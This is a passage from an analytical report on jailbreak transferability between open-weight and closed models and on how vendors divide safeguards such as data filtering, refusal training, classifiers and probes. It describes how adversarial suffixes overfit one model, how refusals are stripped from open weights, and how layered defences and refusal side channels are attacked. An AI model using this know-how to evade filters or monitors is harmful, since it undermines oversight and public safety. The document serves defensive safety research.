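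The size of the effect on a current commercial service is unknown. All three teachers were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and none had filters in front of it. The teacher was at most about twice the size of the student, except in one pair where it was slightly larger than that, while a frontier model may be many times larger than anything an outsider can afford to train. The preprint's finding that similarity levels off early suggests a limit to how closely a small student can approach a very different teacher. Some vendors, however, distil their own closed models into open ones. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's full token scores, so I expect a larger gain in similarity there than in these experiments.

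Distillation doesn't pass on every trait equally. DeepSeek's distilled models had almost none of R1's censorship, while Qwen gained some of Llama's resistance to a jailbreak after training on Llama outputs that included no refusals.

Research on subliminal learning gives a separate reason to care about a model's starting point. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred when both models had started from the same or nearly the same base model, and generally did not otherwise. The likely reason is that the numbers carry small statistical traces of the teacher's weights, which move the student toward the teacher's preference only if the student's weights are arranged the same way.

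Angell sees a close resemblance to his own experiments, since in both cases harmless data changes behaviour that seems unrelated to it. But each of his three pairs combined models from different families, and subliminal learning mostly doesn't work across families, so the same mechanism probably can't explain both. Ordinary answers also carry meaning, so a student may simply learn from them to read questions as its teacher does. The owl experiment measured a preference, not whether a jailbreak that works on the teacher will work on the student. If a vendor builds its open and closed models from one base and trains one on the other's outputs, the safest reading is that removing suspicious examples from the data may not keep the two models' traits apart.

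### Attacks that fit one model too closely

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, argue that attacks often fail to transfer because they overfit the weights of the model they were tuned on. On that source model, the added text draws attention away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose. The text loses much of this effect on the target model, which then detects the purpose and refuses.

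They tested this by asking a model to name the intent of a request, then removing one part of the request at a time to see how much the model's prediction changed. The larger the change, the more that part matters to the model. The source was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and the target the 13-billion version. For a five-word request for help with making a weapon, the shares were:

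| Part of the input | Source, request alone | Source, with gibberish string | Target, with gibberish string |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two words that reveal the purpose | 58% | 15% | 26% |
| The other three words | 42% | 22% | 39% |
| The added string | – | 63% | 35% |

An attack in ordinary language followed the same pattern, with the added text's share falling from 67% on the source to 43% on the target. When Lin and colleagues swapped the two halves of the added text, its share on the source fell from 63% to 40% for the gibberish string and from 67% to 49% for the ordinary-language text. An attack that depends so much on the exact order of its words looks closely fitted to one model.

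The figures support the idea that the attack loses influence on the target better than the idea that the target detects the harmful purpose. The two revealing words had nearly double the share on the target, but so did the three harmless ones. The revealing words made up about 40% of the request's share on both models, and that proportion should have risen if the target had refocused specifically on the harmful purpose. These figures are single examples from one pair of fairly old models, so they illustrate the explanation more than they establish it.

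Other studies support parts of it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) finds that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how strongly a model internally represents a prompt as harmful. It also finds that a correction derived from one class of jailbreaks weakens quite different ones, which suggests that many attacks exploit a common mechanism. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026) studies only gibberish strings. It uses the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal numbers that makes the model refuse when added and comply when subtracted. Transfer depended strongly on how much the request alone activated this pattern, how far the string pushed the model away from it, and how much the string shifted the model in other directions. Similarity in meaning between requests mattered little.

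The importance of the request may also explain why Angell's group found a high AUROC for many pairs of dissimilar models. If some requests barely trigger refusal in any model, attacks on those requests will be strong on the source and succeed on the target whether or not the models are alike.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict good transfer between closely related models, because an attack fitted closely to one model's weights should still work on a model whose weights produce nearly the same representations. They differ most on how transfer changes as an attacker makes an attack stronger on the source model, and on how well a string tuned on one model transfers to a similar but not identical one.

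| Test | If similarity is what matters | If overfitting is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tuning an attack on the source after it first succeeds | Success on the target keeps rising with strength | Success on the target levels off or falls |
| Compare tuned strings with ordinary-language attacks of equal strength | Both transfer better to more similar models | Tuned strings fail except on near-copies |
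| Reorder the parts of an attack | Little connection with transfer | Attacks that survive reordering transfer better |

Llama 2 would be a good place to start testing whether similarity between models explains transfer. Lin's group and Meade's group both found that tuned strings failed to transfer between its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions. One would expect these two models to be very similar, but Angell's group included neither among the 20 it tested. If they turn out to be highly similar and strings that are strong on one still fail on the other, similarity can't fully explain why attacks of this kind transfer.

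I suspect similarity accounts for most of the transfer of ordinary-language attacks, and overfitting for most of the failures of gibberish strings. Angell thinks several mechanisms are probably at work. If I'm right, it makes sense for an assessor with a limited budget to test a commercial service with ordinary-language attacks that were strong on its closest open relative, collecting several answers to each, before spending anything on tuned strings.

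## Deciding which safeguards belong in the weights and which in the service

The vendor of an open model cannot control what people do with the download. It can decide which safeguards to build into the weights, where anyone can inspect and change them, and which to run on its own servers.

### Seven safeguards compared

In the table, "staged access" means giving a model, or its riskier abilities, to a small vetted group first.

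| Safeguard | What it stops | Survives release of the weights? | Can outsiders study it offline? | Can the vendor repair it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of pre-training data | Use of dangerous knowledge that the model never learned | Largely, though further training can add the knowledge | Yes, by testing and retraining the model | Only by training a new model; old copies stay in use |
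| Refusal training | Plain harmful requests and many jailbreaks | Only in unaltered copies | Yes | In the service, but not in existing downloads |
| System prompt | Unwanted behaviour in a particular product | No; each deployer writes one | Only how well the model follows prompts | In the service, almost at once |
| Input and output filters | Harmful exchanges that get past refusal training | No; users can switch off any filter that comes with the model | Only if the vendor publishes the filter | In the service, without changing the main model |
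| Account monitoring | Repeated attempts, or attempts spread over many requests | No | No | In the service |
| Identity checks | Anonymous misuse and the return of banned users | No | No | In the service |
| Staged access | Misuse by people the vendor has not vetted | No; it ends when the weights are public | No | Until publication |

Most of the "no" entries arise because whoever runs a model also decides what runs alongside it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider filters well worth releasing with an open model but point out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

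A hosted model is also easier to repair than an open-weight one. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that for users' own copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper's group wrote. OpenAI had also adjusted GPT-4o's system prompt. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

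Staged access gives a vendor some time to find problems before release becomes irreversible. The simplest form is a trial with selected users. A vendor can also keep some of the network's layers on its own servers, but Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct them. Nobody yet knows how hard that is for large models.

### How refusal training fares once the weights are public

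10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts the models on Hugging Face that have been altered to stop refusing requests. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published 3,471 of these models, and others made 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until late 2025. Then new software automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

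Journalists have found similar growth. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the number of models with one common type of alteration rose from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in 2026. CBS News later found more than 8,000 under the same label. These figures come from the site's listings and probably include many copies, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3,471 originals.

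Taking down one altered model has little effect, because copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. One account that had published 936 of the compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but the count still included thousands of copies from other accounts.

The number of altered models is a poor measure of harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. Security researchers, for example, need models that will discuss attacks.

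Developers have tried to make safety training harder to remove, and they often claim in their own papers that it withstands thousands of examples of hostile retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last only several hundred training steps when a different team attacks them, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

A vendor should therefore judge a release by what the model can do without its refusals. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b by training private copies to comply with unsafe requests and to score as high as possible on biology and hacking tests. Its safety advisers concluded that even then the model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both areas. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. Casper's group knows of no other leading open model whose developer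 reported such a test before release.

### Why a vendor should keep refusal training anyway

Refusal training fails against a person who both controls the weights and wants a harmful answer, but often there is no such person. If a school runs an open model as a homework helper, the pupils can type whatever they like but can't retrain the model, so its refusals still protect them. Training against prompt injection also helps in open models, because an attacker who hides instructions in an email usually has no control over the assistant that reads it.

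In the commercial service, refusal training reduces how much the filters have to catch. OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 on prompts that specialists with biosafety-related PhDs had used to try to extract forbidden biological information. With safety training alone, the model gave a safe answer 92.1% of the time. The service also has two filters, the first of which recognised 96.0% of biology-related conversations. The second caught 83.8% of the dangerous exchanges in a deliberately hard test.

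If a model without safety training gave harmful answers to all of 1,000 prompts like the specialists', and the filters performed as they did in their own tests, the filters would catch about 80% of those answers (0.960 × 0.838) and roughly 196 would reach the user. With safety training, the model would give only 79 harmful answers, and about 15 of those would get past the filters.

The figure of 15 assumes that the model and the filters fail independently, which is probably wrong, since a request obscure enough to get past the model may also get past a filter. But OpenAI built the second filter's test partly from cases that an earlier version had missed, so that filter may do better on other prompts. Either way, a vendor that dropped refusal training would depend much more on its filters.

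Anthropic's researchers seem to attach less importance to the model's own refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that how well the whole system resists jailbreaks depends mainly on the strength of the filters. But the filters they tested cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A service may have weaker filters, or none, for harassment or fraud, and the model's refusals matter more there.

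### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, while refusal training leaves it in. Filtering is the hardest to undo of the safeguards that stay in the weights.

The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering began by flagging every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of those in the main training stage. A more precise version, used for the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests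 unrelated to biology.

The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models, using about 300 million tokens of specialist text. The models still substantially resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training defences in the comparison lasted. Those defences lost much of their effect even after training on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company that customises an open model could remove such a defence by accident.

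Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien's group acknowledges that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. It is still unclear how much material an attacker would need.

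Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract before the question, the filtered models answered well. One of the post-training defences reduced this, but nothing they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. The vendor of a closed service could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology and opening that database only to trusted researchers.

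For harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge, filtering the training data seems to do little. Models trained on text without toxic content were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a tendency to insult people or comply with bad requests can emerge without such documents. If they're right, refusal training and data filtering address different problems, and an open model needs both.

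Cyber capabilities are probably the hardest case. Attacking and defending a computer system require much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate the two as an open question. A developer could remove malware tutorials from the training data, but a model that understands ordinary code well may work out much of their content. Removing enough code to prevent this would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

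Even in biology, the evidence is mixed. Casper's group reports that a separate study found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Vendors rarely disclose how much data they removed, so it's hard to say why the results differ. OpenAI may have filtered less strictly, or gpt-oss may have learned the same facts from documents that the filter missed. OpenAI also trained its attack version to browse the web, and no data filter can block information that a model looks up. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak by current standards, so a vendor shouldn't assume that its own filter works as well until it has tried to retrain the finished model.

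### What vendors put around their models

People who deploy gpt-oss have to add any safety layers themselves. OpenAI says deployers can also train the model further against jailbreaks they encounter, or monitor its written reasoning, which should be informative because OpenAI didn't train the model to hide bad intentions there.

OpenAI runs those safeguards itself for GPT-5. A fast classifier detects biology and passes relevant conversations to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. Both check user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. OpenAI also scans conversations to find suspicious accounts, has specialists review them, bans users and tries to stop them from returning under new names. Developers who build on GPT-5 may have to supply identity or payment information, and they can tag each of their own users so that OpenAI can block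 one person without cutting off the whole application. Vetted life scientists can apply for a less restricted version.

These layers helped in testing. Nineteen specialists spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks and reported 46. Three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a biological weapon, and it says the second filter would have blocked all three. FAR.AI, an outside research group, found a possible way past the whole system, but it made the answers much worse. OpenAI has released several models since this card appeared in August 2025, and their safeguards may differ.

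Anthropic's main filters for weapons-related requests are its constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier checks requests and another checks answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

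The newer design is partly inside the model. Its first stage is a probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal numbers, which checks every exchange as the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated those numbers. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the combined score decides the outcome. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 5.5% of traffic went to the second stage and 0.05% of requests scored high enough for a refusal.

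Testers spent roughly 1,736 hours attacking this system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. None found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results are encouraging, but a slightly earlier version had also passed this test in Anthropic's bounty programme before outside experts broke it with automated tools and considerable effort. The probe ties part of the filter to one model's weights, which makes the filter less independent if the vendor later publishes a closely related model.

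Safety training is the main safeguard that Google, Meta and Mistral ship with their open weights. 10a Labs lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models among the families that typically include it. These three families account for 84% of the altered Western models whose origin 10a Labs could identify, most likely because they are so widely used. Meta is one of several developers that mention removing harmful material from training data, but O'Brien's group found that none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

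### One vendor, two models

Suppose a vendor sells a large commercial assistant that could give real help with dangerous biology, and wants to publish a smaller sibling. Tests show that the sibling can't give such help even after somebody has trained away its refusals. The vendor might divide the safeguards like this:

| Component | Share it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety policy | Yes | Outsiders can infer most of it from either model's answers |
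| Filter for pre-training data | Yes, perhaps with stricter settings for the open model | It removes knowledge, and knowing how it works doesn't restore that knowledge |
| Refusal examples for everyday harms | Yes | They protect the users of both models |
| Refusal examples for severe harms | Probably not | Separate examples may stop the models from failing on the same requests |
| System prompt | No; publish a separate sample | The vendor can change its own prompt at any time |
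| Input and output filters | No | Attackers can't practise offline on filters they don't have |

OpenAI's choices for gpt-oss match at least the first two rows. Keeping the service's filters private takes little extra work, because the vendor needs them for the commercial model anyway.

The difficult choice is whether to write a second set of refusal examples for severe harms, so that the open-weight and commercial models don't share one. Jailbreaks transfer well from gpt-oss-120b to the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but nobody knows how much of this is due to the models' refusal examples. If the transfer comes mainly from pre-training, a second set will hardly reduce it. The benefit would also be small if the vendor trained the open-weight model on the commercial model's answers, since Angell's group found that training on even harmless answers makes attacks transfer better.

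Training the two models on separate safety examples takes more work. If the vendor has 5,000 examples of severe harms and a specialist needs half an hour to write and check each one, a second set takes 2,500 hours, well over a year of one person's work. The vendor then has to test both models separately, which could delay the release by several weeks. It could avoid writing a second set by dividing the existing examples between the models, but each model would then learn from only half as many.

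Separate examples can also lead to more wrongly refused requests, because the two models will refuse slightly different things. A hospital might test its questions on the open sibling, move to the commercial model and find that it declines some of them. Filters wrongly block further requests. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 10 million requests a day blocks 5,000 of them, and at the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers it would block 38,000. Some of these are real attempts at misuse, but others come from people with urgent and legitimate work. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, closed models' safeguards misclassified its analysis as an attempted exploit, so Hugging Face used open models instead.

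A vendor could reasonably share everything between the two models except the filters and the system prompt. The open model would then be trained on the vendor's best refusal examples, and when outside researchers reported a weakness in it, the vendor would often learn of a weakness in the commercial model too. The vendor could spend the 2,500 hours on its filters, which it can repair after an attack.

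This vendor could run a small trial to find out whether separation is worth it. It would write separate examples for one category, perhaps 500 of them, train a second copy of the sibling on these instead of the shared ones, and attack the commercial model with jailbreaks prepared on each copy. If the success rate falls from 30% with the first copy to 15% with the second, the other 4,500 examples are probably worth writing. If it falls only to 28%, the vendor should share the examples and assign the specialists to the filters.

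## Keeping the service's filters independent of what has been released

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 suggested that about 15 of 1,000 dangerous prompts would get past both the model's safety training and the service's filters if the two fail independently. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, about 48 would get through. Publishing an open model can increase the number that get through, because the filter may have the same blind spots as the published weights. If the vendor has also published a filter, attackers can practise on that.

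### What shared misses cost

Take a model and a filter that each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is 25 attacks in 10,000. If their misses tend to coincide, the joint rate is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the miss rate of each and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.0025 + 0.01425, or about 1.7%.

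| Correlation | Attacks in 10,000 that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 73 |
| 0.3 | 168 |
| 0.6 | 310 |
| 1 | 500 |

If the correlation between the model's failures and the filter's is 0.3, the filter misses about one in three of the attacks that get past the model, compared with one in twenty if the failures are independent. If the correlation is 1, the filter adds no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures always coincide, the ten together still fail 10% of the time.

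A fairly small shared weakness is enough to produce a correlation of 0.3. In the example, about 155 of the 10,000 attacks would have to exploit a weakness that the model and filter share, and another dozen or so would get past both by coincidence. Reliability engineers call a shared weakness of this kind a common cause, and *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) notes that it can dominate the joint failure rate when each barrier rarely fails on its own.

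When the two miss rates differ, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A vendor can use this to compare two ways of improving a filter. Starting from miss rates of 5% each and a correlation of 0.3, halving the filter's miss rate lowers the rate at which both miss from 1.7% to 1.1%, while halving the correlation lowers it to 1.0%. Reducing the correlation can therefore help as much as halving the filter's miss rate, though vendors usually measure only accuracy.

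### Measured correlations

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Some safeguards were language models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 fixed text patterns.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
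|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43. Buying the second judge from another company doesn't remove the correlation, since every pair of judges was clearly correlated, including pairs of an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. The rules were close to independent of the judges, probably because rules match text without interpreting it.

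But the rules are also the easiest safeguard to get around. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection they hadn't been written for, and Yang points out that somebody familiar with the patterns could phrase a dangerous action to avoid them all. The test included no attacks adapted to the safeguards, so the 1.3% doesn't show how the pair would perform against them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, assumed an attacker who knows the defence. They put seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna and attacked each one separately with 100 harmful requests. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the strongest one, a separate filter with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the requests that got through was 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two runs of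 the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62.

These correlations can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers tailored the prompts to each safeguard. They show which requests were vulnerable, but not whether a single prompt would get past two safeguards. When the researchers attacked the assembled system, more attacks succeeded than the separate measurements had predicted, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The system also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

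Anthropic has found one combination that does better, a classifier paired with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two separate classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with the larger classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than pairing the two classifiers did.

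### What can tie a filter to a released model

| Shared part | Why misses may coincide | What it takes to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Both interpret a disguised request in much the same way | Building the filter on a model the vendor hasn't released |
| Training data | An attack type missing from the examples is new to both | Collecting or generating separate examples |
| Tokenizer | Both receive unusual spellings or rare scripts as the same odd fragments | Retraining much of the filter, or starting from another model |
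| Written policy | Neither blocks something the policy forgot to forbid | Correcting the policy, since a second one may have the same gap |

A shared base model is probably the strongest of these ties, because attacks transfer better between models that represent requests similarly. Models with the same base also share a tokenizer and much of their training data.

Sharing safety data matters less than one might expect, since Anthropic's probe and classifiers learned from the same kind of examples and still made fairly different mistakes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI used its latest safety datasets for gpt-oss. If the company's filters also learned from those datasets, an attack type missing from the data could get past both the model and the filters, but it isn't public whether they did.

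A shared policy is the weakest connection between the service's filter and what has been released. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gave OpenAI's open filter the same 14 hazard categories that Meta's open filter, Llama Guard, uses. OpenAI's filter withstood jailbreaks better, so filters with the same rules can differ in how easily attackers get past them. A vendor also wants its model and filter to agree on what is forbidden.

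A probe offers much less protection once attackers have the weights of the model it reads. One probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed built on Vicuna was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones and blocked 89% of the harmful ones, but it blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had prepared with access to the probe.

### Filters that anyone can download

Meta, Google and OpenAI have released filters with open weights. Google built ShieldGemma from its open model Gemma 2, and OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss. Someone who puts gpt-oss-safeguard in front of gpt-oss therefore uses a model and a filter that share a base, tokenizer and pre-training data.

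A released filter matters to the vendor's own service to the extent that it resembles the private one. An outsider can't tell from ShieldGemma's base model what Google puts in front of Gemini, and the same is true of Llama Guard and Meta's services. OpenAI has been more specific. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the released filter "an open-weight implementation of an approach we developed internally", in a tool named Safety Reasoner. Both the released filter and Safety Reasoner read a written policy along with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* refers to "the internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard", which suggests a closer relation but may just be loose wording.

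Safety Reasoner is part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and also checks the output of OpenAI's image generator and its video model, Sora 2. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares Safety Reasoner with the open filter. The first row below shows the share of items that a model classified correctly under several policies at once. The other two rows show F1 scores, which combine missed harmful items and false alarms into one number.

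| Test | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Safety Reasoner | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several policies at once | 46.3% | 52.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 82.9% | 82.8% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| ToxicChat, a public set of user queries | 79.3% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 76.7% |

The open filter is nearly as accurate as the private one on the two public sets but clearly worse on the harder internal test. As with refusal rates, similar scores don't show that two filters miss the same items. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often the two make the same mistakes.

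OpenAI also lets developers query other filters through its Moderation API, and it uses "models like those" as a fast first stage for topics such as biology. An attacker therefore has access to models related to those in both stages, but not to OpenAI's internal policy text. OpenAI supplies that text to Safety Reasoner with each item and can change it at any time.

An open counterpart can help attackers even when the model and filter fail independently. Suppose practice on it raises the private filter's miss rate from 5% to 30% for the attacker's prompts, while the model still misses 5%. The share of prompts that both miss rises from 0.25% to 1.5%, nearly as much as if the two failures had a correlation of 0.3 instead.

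### Recommendations from an attack on a layered defence

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *STACK* that attacks prepared on a stand-in for a layered defence succeeded in 33% of cases, against 71% with direct access to the target. The researchers used different versions of their attack in the two tests, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of direct access. Their summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), adds that the models were probably much smaller than commercial ones and that the tests covered only English requests about weapons. However, the tests favoured the defence by allowing the filters to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real service could tolerate.

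Some of their advice concerns what a service reveals when it refuses:

- Refusals should look the same whether a filter or the model declined. The main model can write the refusal in both cases.
- Refusals should take equally long. A service can achieve this by running a request through every stage even after one has flagged it.

Anthropic's API has told users which component blocked a request to Claude Opus 4, and outsiders have been able to work it out for GPT-5. To hide this, a service can run the remaining stages even after one blocks a request, which takes little extra compute if it refuses as few requests as Anthropic's does. Hiding it is a bigger problem for honest assessors, who need to know which safeguard acted. A vendor could give approved assessors a detailed log and everyone else a uniform refusal.

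McKenzie and colleagues consider transfer harder to prevent. They advise vendors not to expose their filters, or close siblings of them, through open releases or moderation APIs. OpenAI's releases fit poorly with this advice, although it isn't clear how closely the released models are related to its private filters. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest making the private filter different from any stand-in an attacker could use, either by training it on proprietary data or by starting from an unpublished base model. Anthropic took the second approach when it built its larger classifier from the closed Claude Haiku 4.5. A different architecture may also help, as it did with the probe.

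A vendor doesn't necessarily give up much quality by avoiding the open filters. In the same study, Gemma 2 with a few worked examples in its prompt did better than ShieldGemma, a filter Google trained from Gemma 2.

### Whether secrecy helps

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers still widely apply this principle. If a filter stops attacks only because attackers don't know how it works, one leak can defeat it, and the vendor may not find out until later.

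One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, for example, blocks text that looks statistically unlikely. It stopped every prompt from one attack method but none of the 100 prompts from another that took the safeguard into account. A vendor that had tested only the first method would have missed this weakness.

Openness also brings in testers who find what the vendor missed. Further testing of Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which checked requests and answers separately, exposed two kinds of weakness. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, and testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. (They found only two in the new version, so the improvement is hard to measure precisely.)

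The case for secrecy rests on today's filters being much weaker than a good cipher. If every filter has weaknesses, making them slow to find is worthwhile. Suppose a vendor changes its filter every four weeks and each change defeats the existing attacks. An attacker who needs three weeks to prepare an attack can use it for 7 days out of 28. If an open counterpart cuts preparation to three days, the attacker can use it for 25.

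This argument's weak point is its assumption that each change defeats existing attacks. A new key makes the old one useless, but a filter retrained from the same base on mostly the same data may well keep its old weaknesses. Secrecy therefore protects the filter for less time than the example suggests, unless the vendor changes something the attack depends on.

The two positions are compatible if the vendor builds the filter to withstand attacks from people who know its design, and keeps private only the parts it can replace.

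| Make public | Keep private and replaceable |
|---|---|
| How many stages there are and what each one reads | The current weights |
| The broad categories of forbidden content | Detailed rules for borderline cases |
| Miss rates and false refusals, including results from informed attackers | Training examples and the thresholds for blocking |

Anthropic's practice is close to this. It has published its filter's design, base model and false-refusal rate, and FAR.AI and British and American government institutes have tested versions of the filter. A vendor can check whether its filter depends too much on secrecy by also giving a few trusted testers the information in the private column. If the attack success rate rises from 1% to 3%, secrecy is a useful extra, but if it rises to 60%, the filter needs replacing, even if the secret has held so far.

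### Retraining after a new attack

A private filter is most useful if the vendor can change it quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a vendor can learn from a single example of each new attack. They used six types of jailbreak and protected three models, including GPT-4o, with Llama Guard 2. The best of their five methods worked like this:

1. Take one successful example of each type of jailbreak.
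2. Have a language model write 1,000 similar prompts for each type.
3. Train the filter on these, along with ordinary harmless requests.
4. Set the blocking threshold so that the filter refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

The retrained filter cut the success rate of the types of attack it was trained on by a factor of more than 240, and of variants it hadn't trained on by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit came from the second step, adding the generated prompts to the training data, which lowered the average success rate across both groups of attacks from about 12% with the original examples alone to 1.3%. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on the original types of attack but much worse on the variants.

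These results are from 2024, and newer attacks may be harder to learn from one example. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the vendor could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is often the hardest part. Suppose 200 people a day use a new jailbreak, and the vendor takes three days to notice it and another day to retrain and test the filter. By then the service has given 800 harmful answers. If the attackers then switch to variants and their success rate falls by a factor of 15, about 13 attempts a day still succeed.

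A vendor can probably tolerate that for insults or spam. If one answer could help someone build a weapon, the repair may come too late, so the service depends on the safeguards it had on the first day. Peng's group acknowledges that attackers who know how a vendor retrains might also design attacks that are hard to learn from.

OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's written policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, and it often starts a new product with stricter policies that it adjusts later. Updating a policy works when the filter interpreted the content correctly but the policy allowed it. It probably helps much less when an attack disguises the content so well that the filter misinterprets it.

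An open release can help a vendor retrain its private filter sooner. Researchers often publish jailbreaks for open models, and the vendor can train the filter on these before anyone tries them on the commercial service. It would have to do this quickly, since attackers can read the same publications.

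## Testing what an open release adds to the risk of the commercial model

A vendor can measure how much an open model would help attackers against its commercial service. It should do this before publishing the weights, because it can't recall them afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that being unable to recall the weights makes every check before an open release more important.

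The test should measure what attackers would gain over what they can already do. If attacks prepared on the new open model succeed against the service 4% of the time, and attacks prepared on a competitor's open model succeed just as often, the release gives attackers almost nothing new. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to dangerous capabilities, arguing that an open model adds little risk if it only offers capabilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

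### Three comparisons

| Where testers prepare the attacks | What the success rate on the service shows |
|---|---|
| On the open sibling | What attackers could do after the release |
| On an unrelated open model of similar strength | What they can already do with somebody else's weights |
| On the service itself, through its public interface | What they can already do without any weights |

Testers should use the same requests in all three. The release adds risk to the extent that the first success rate exceeds the higher of the other two.

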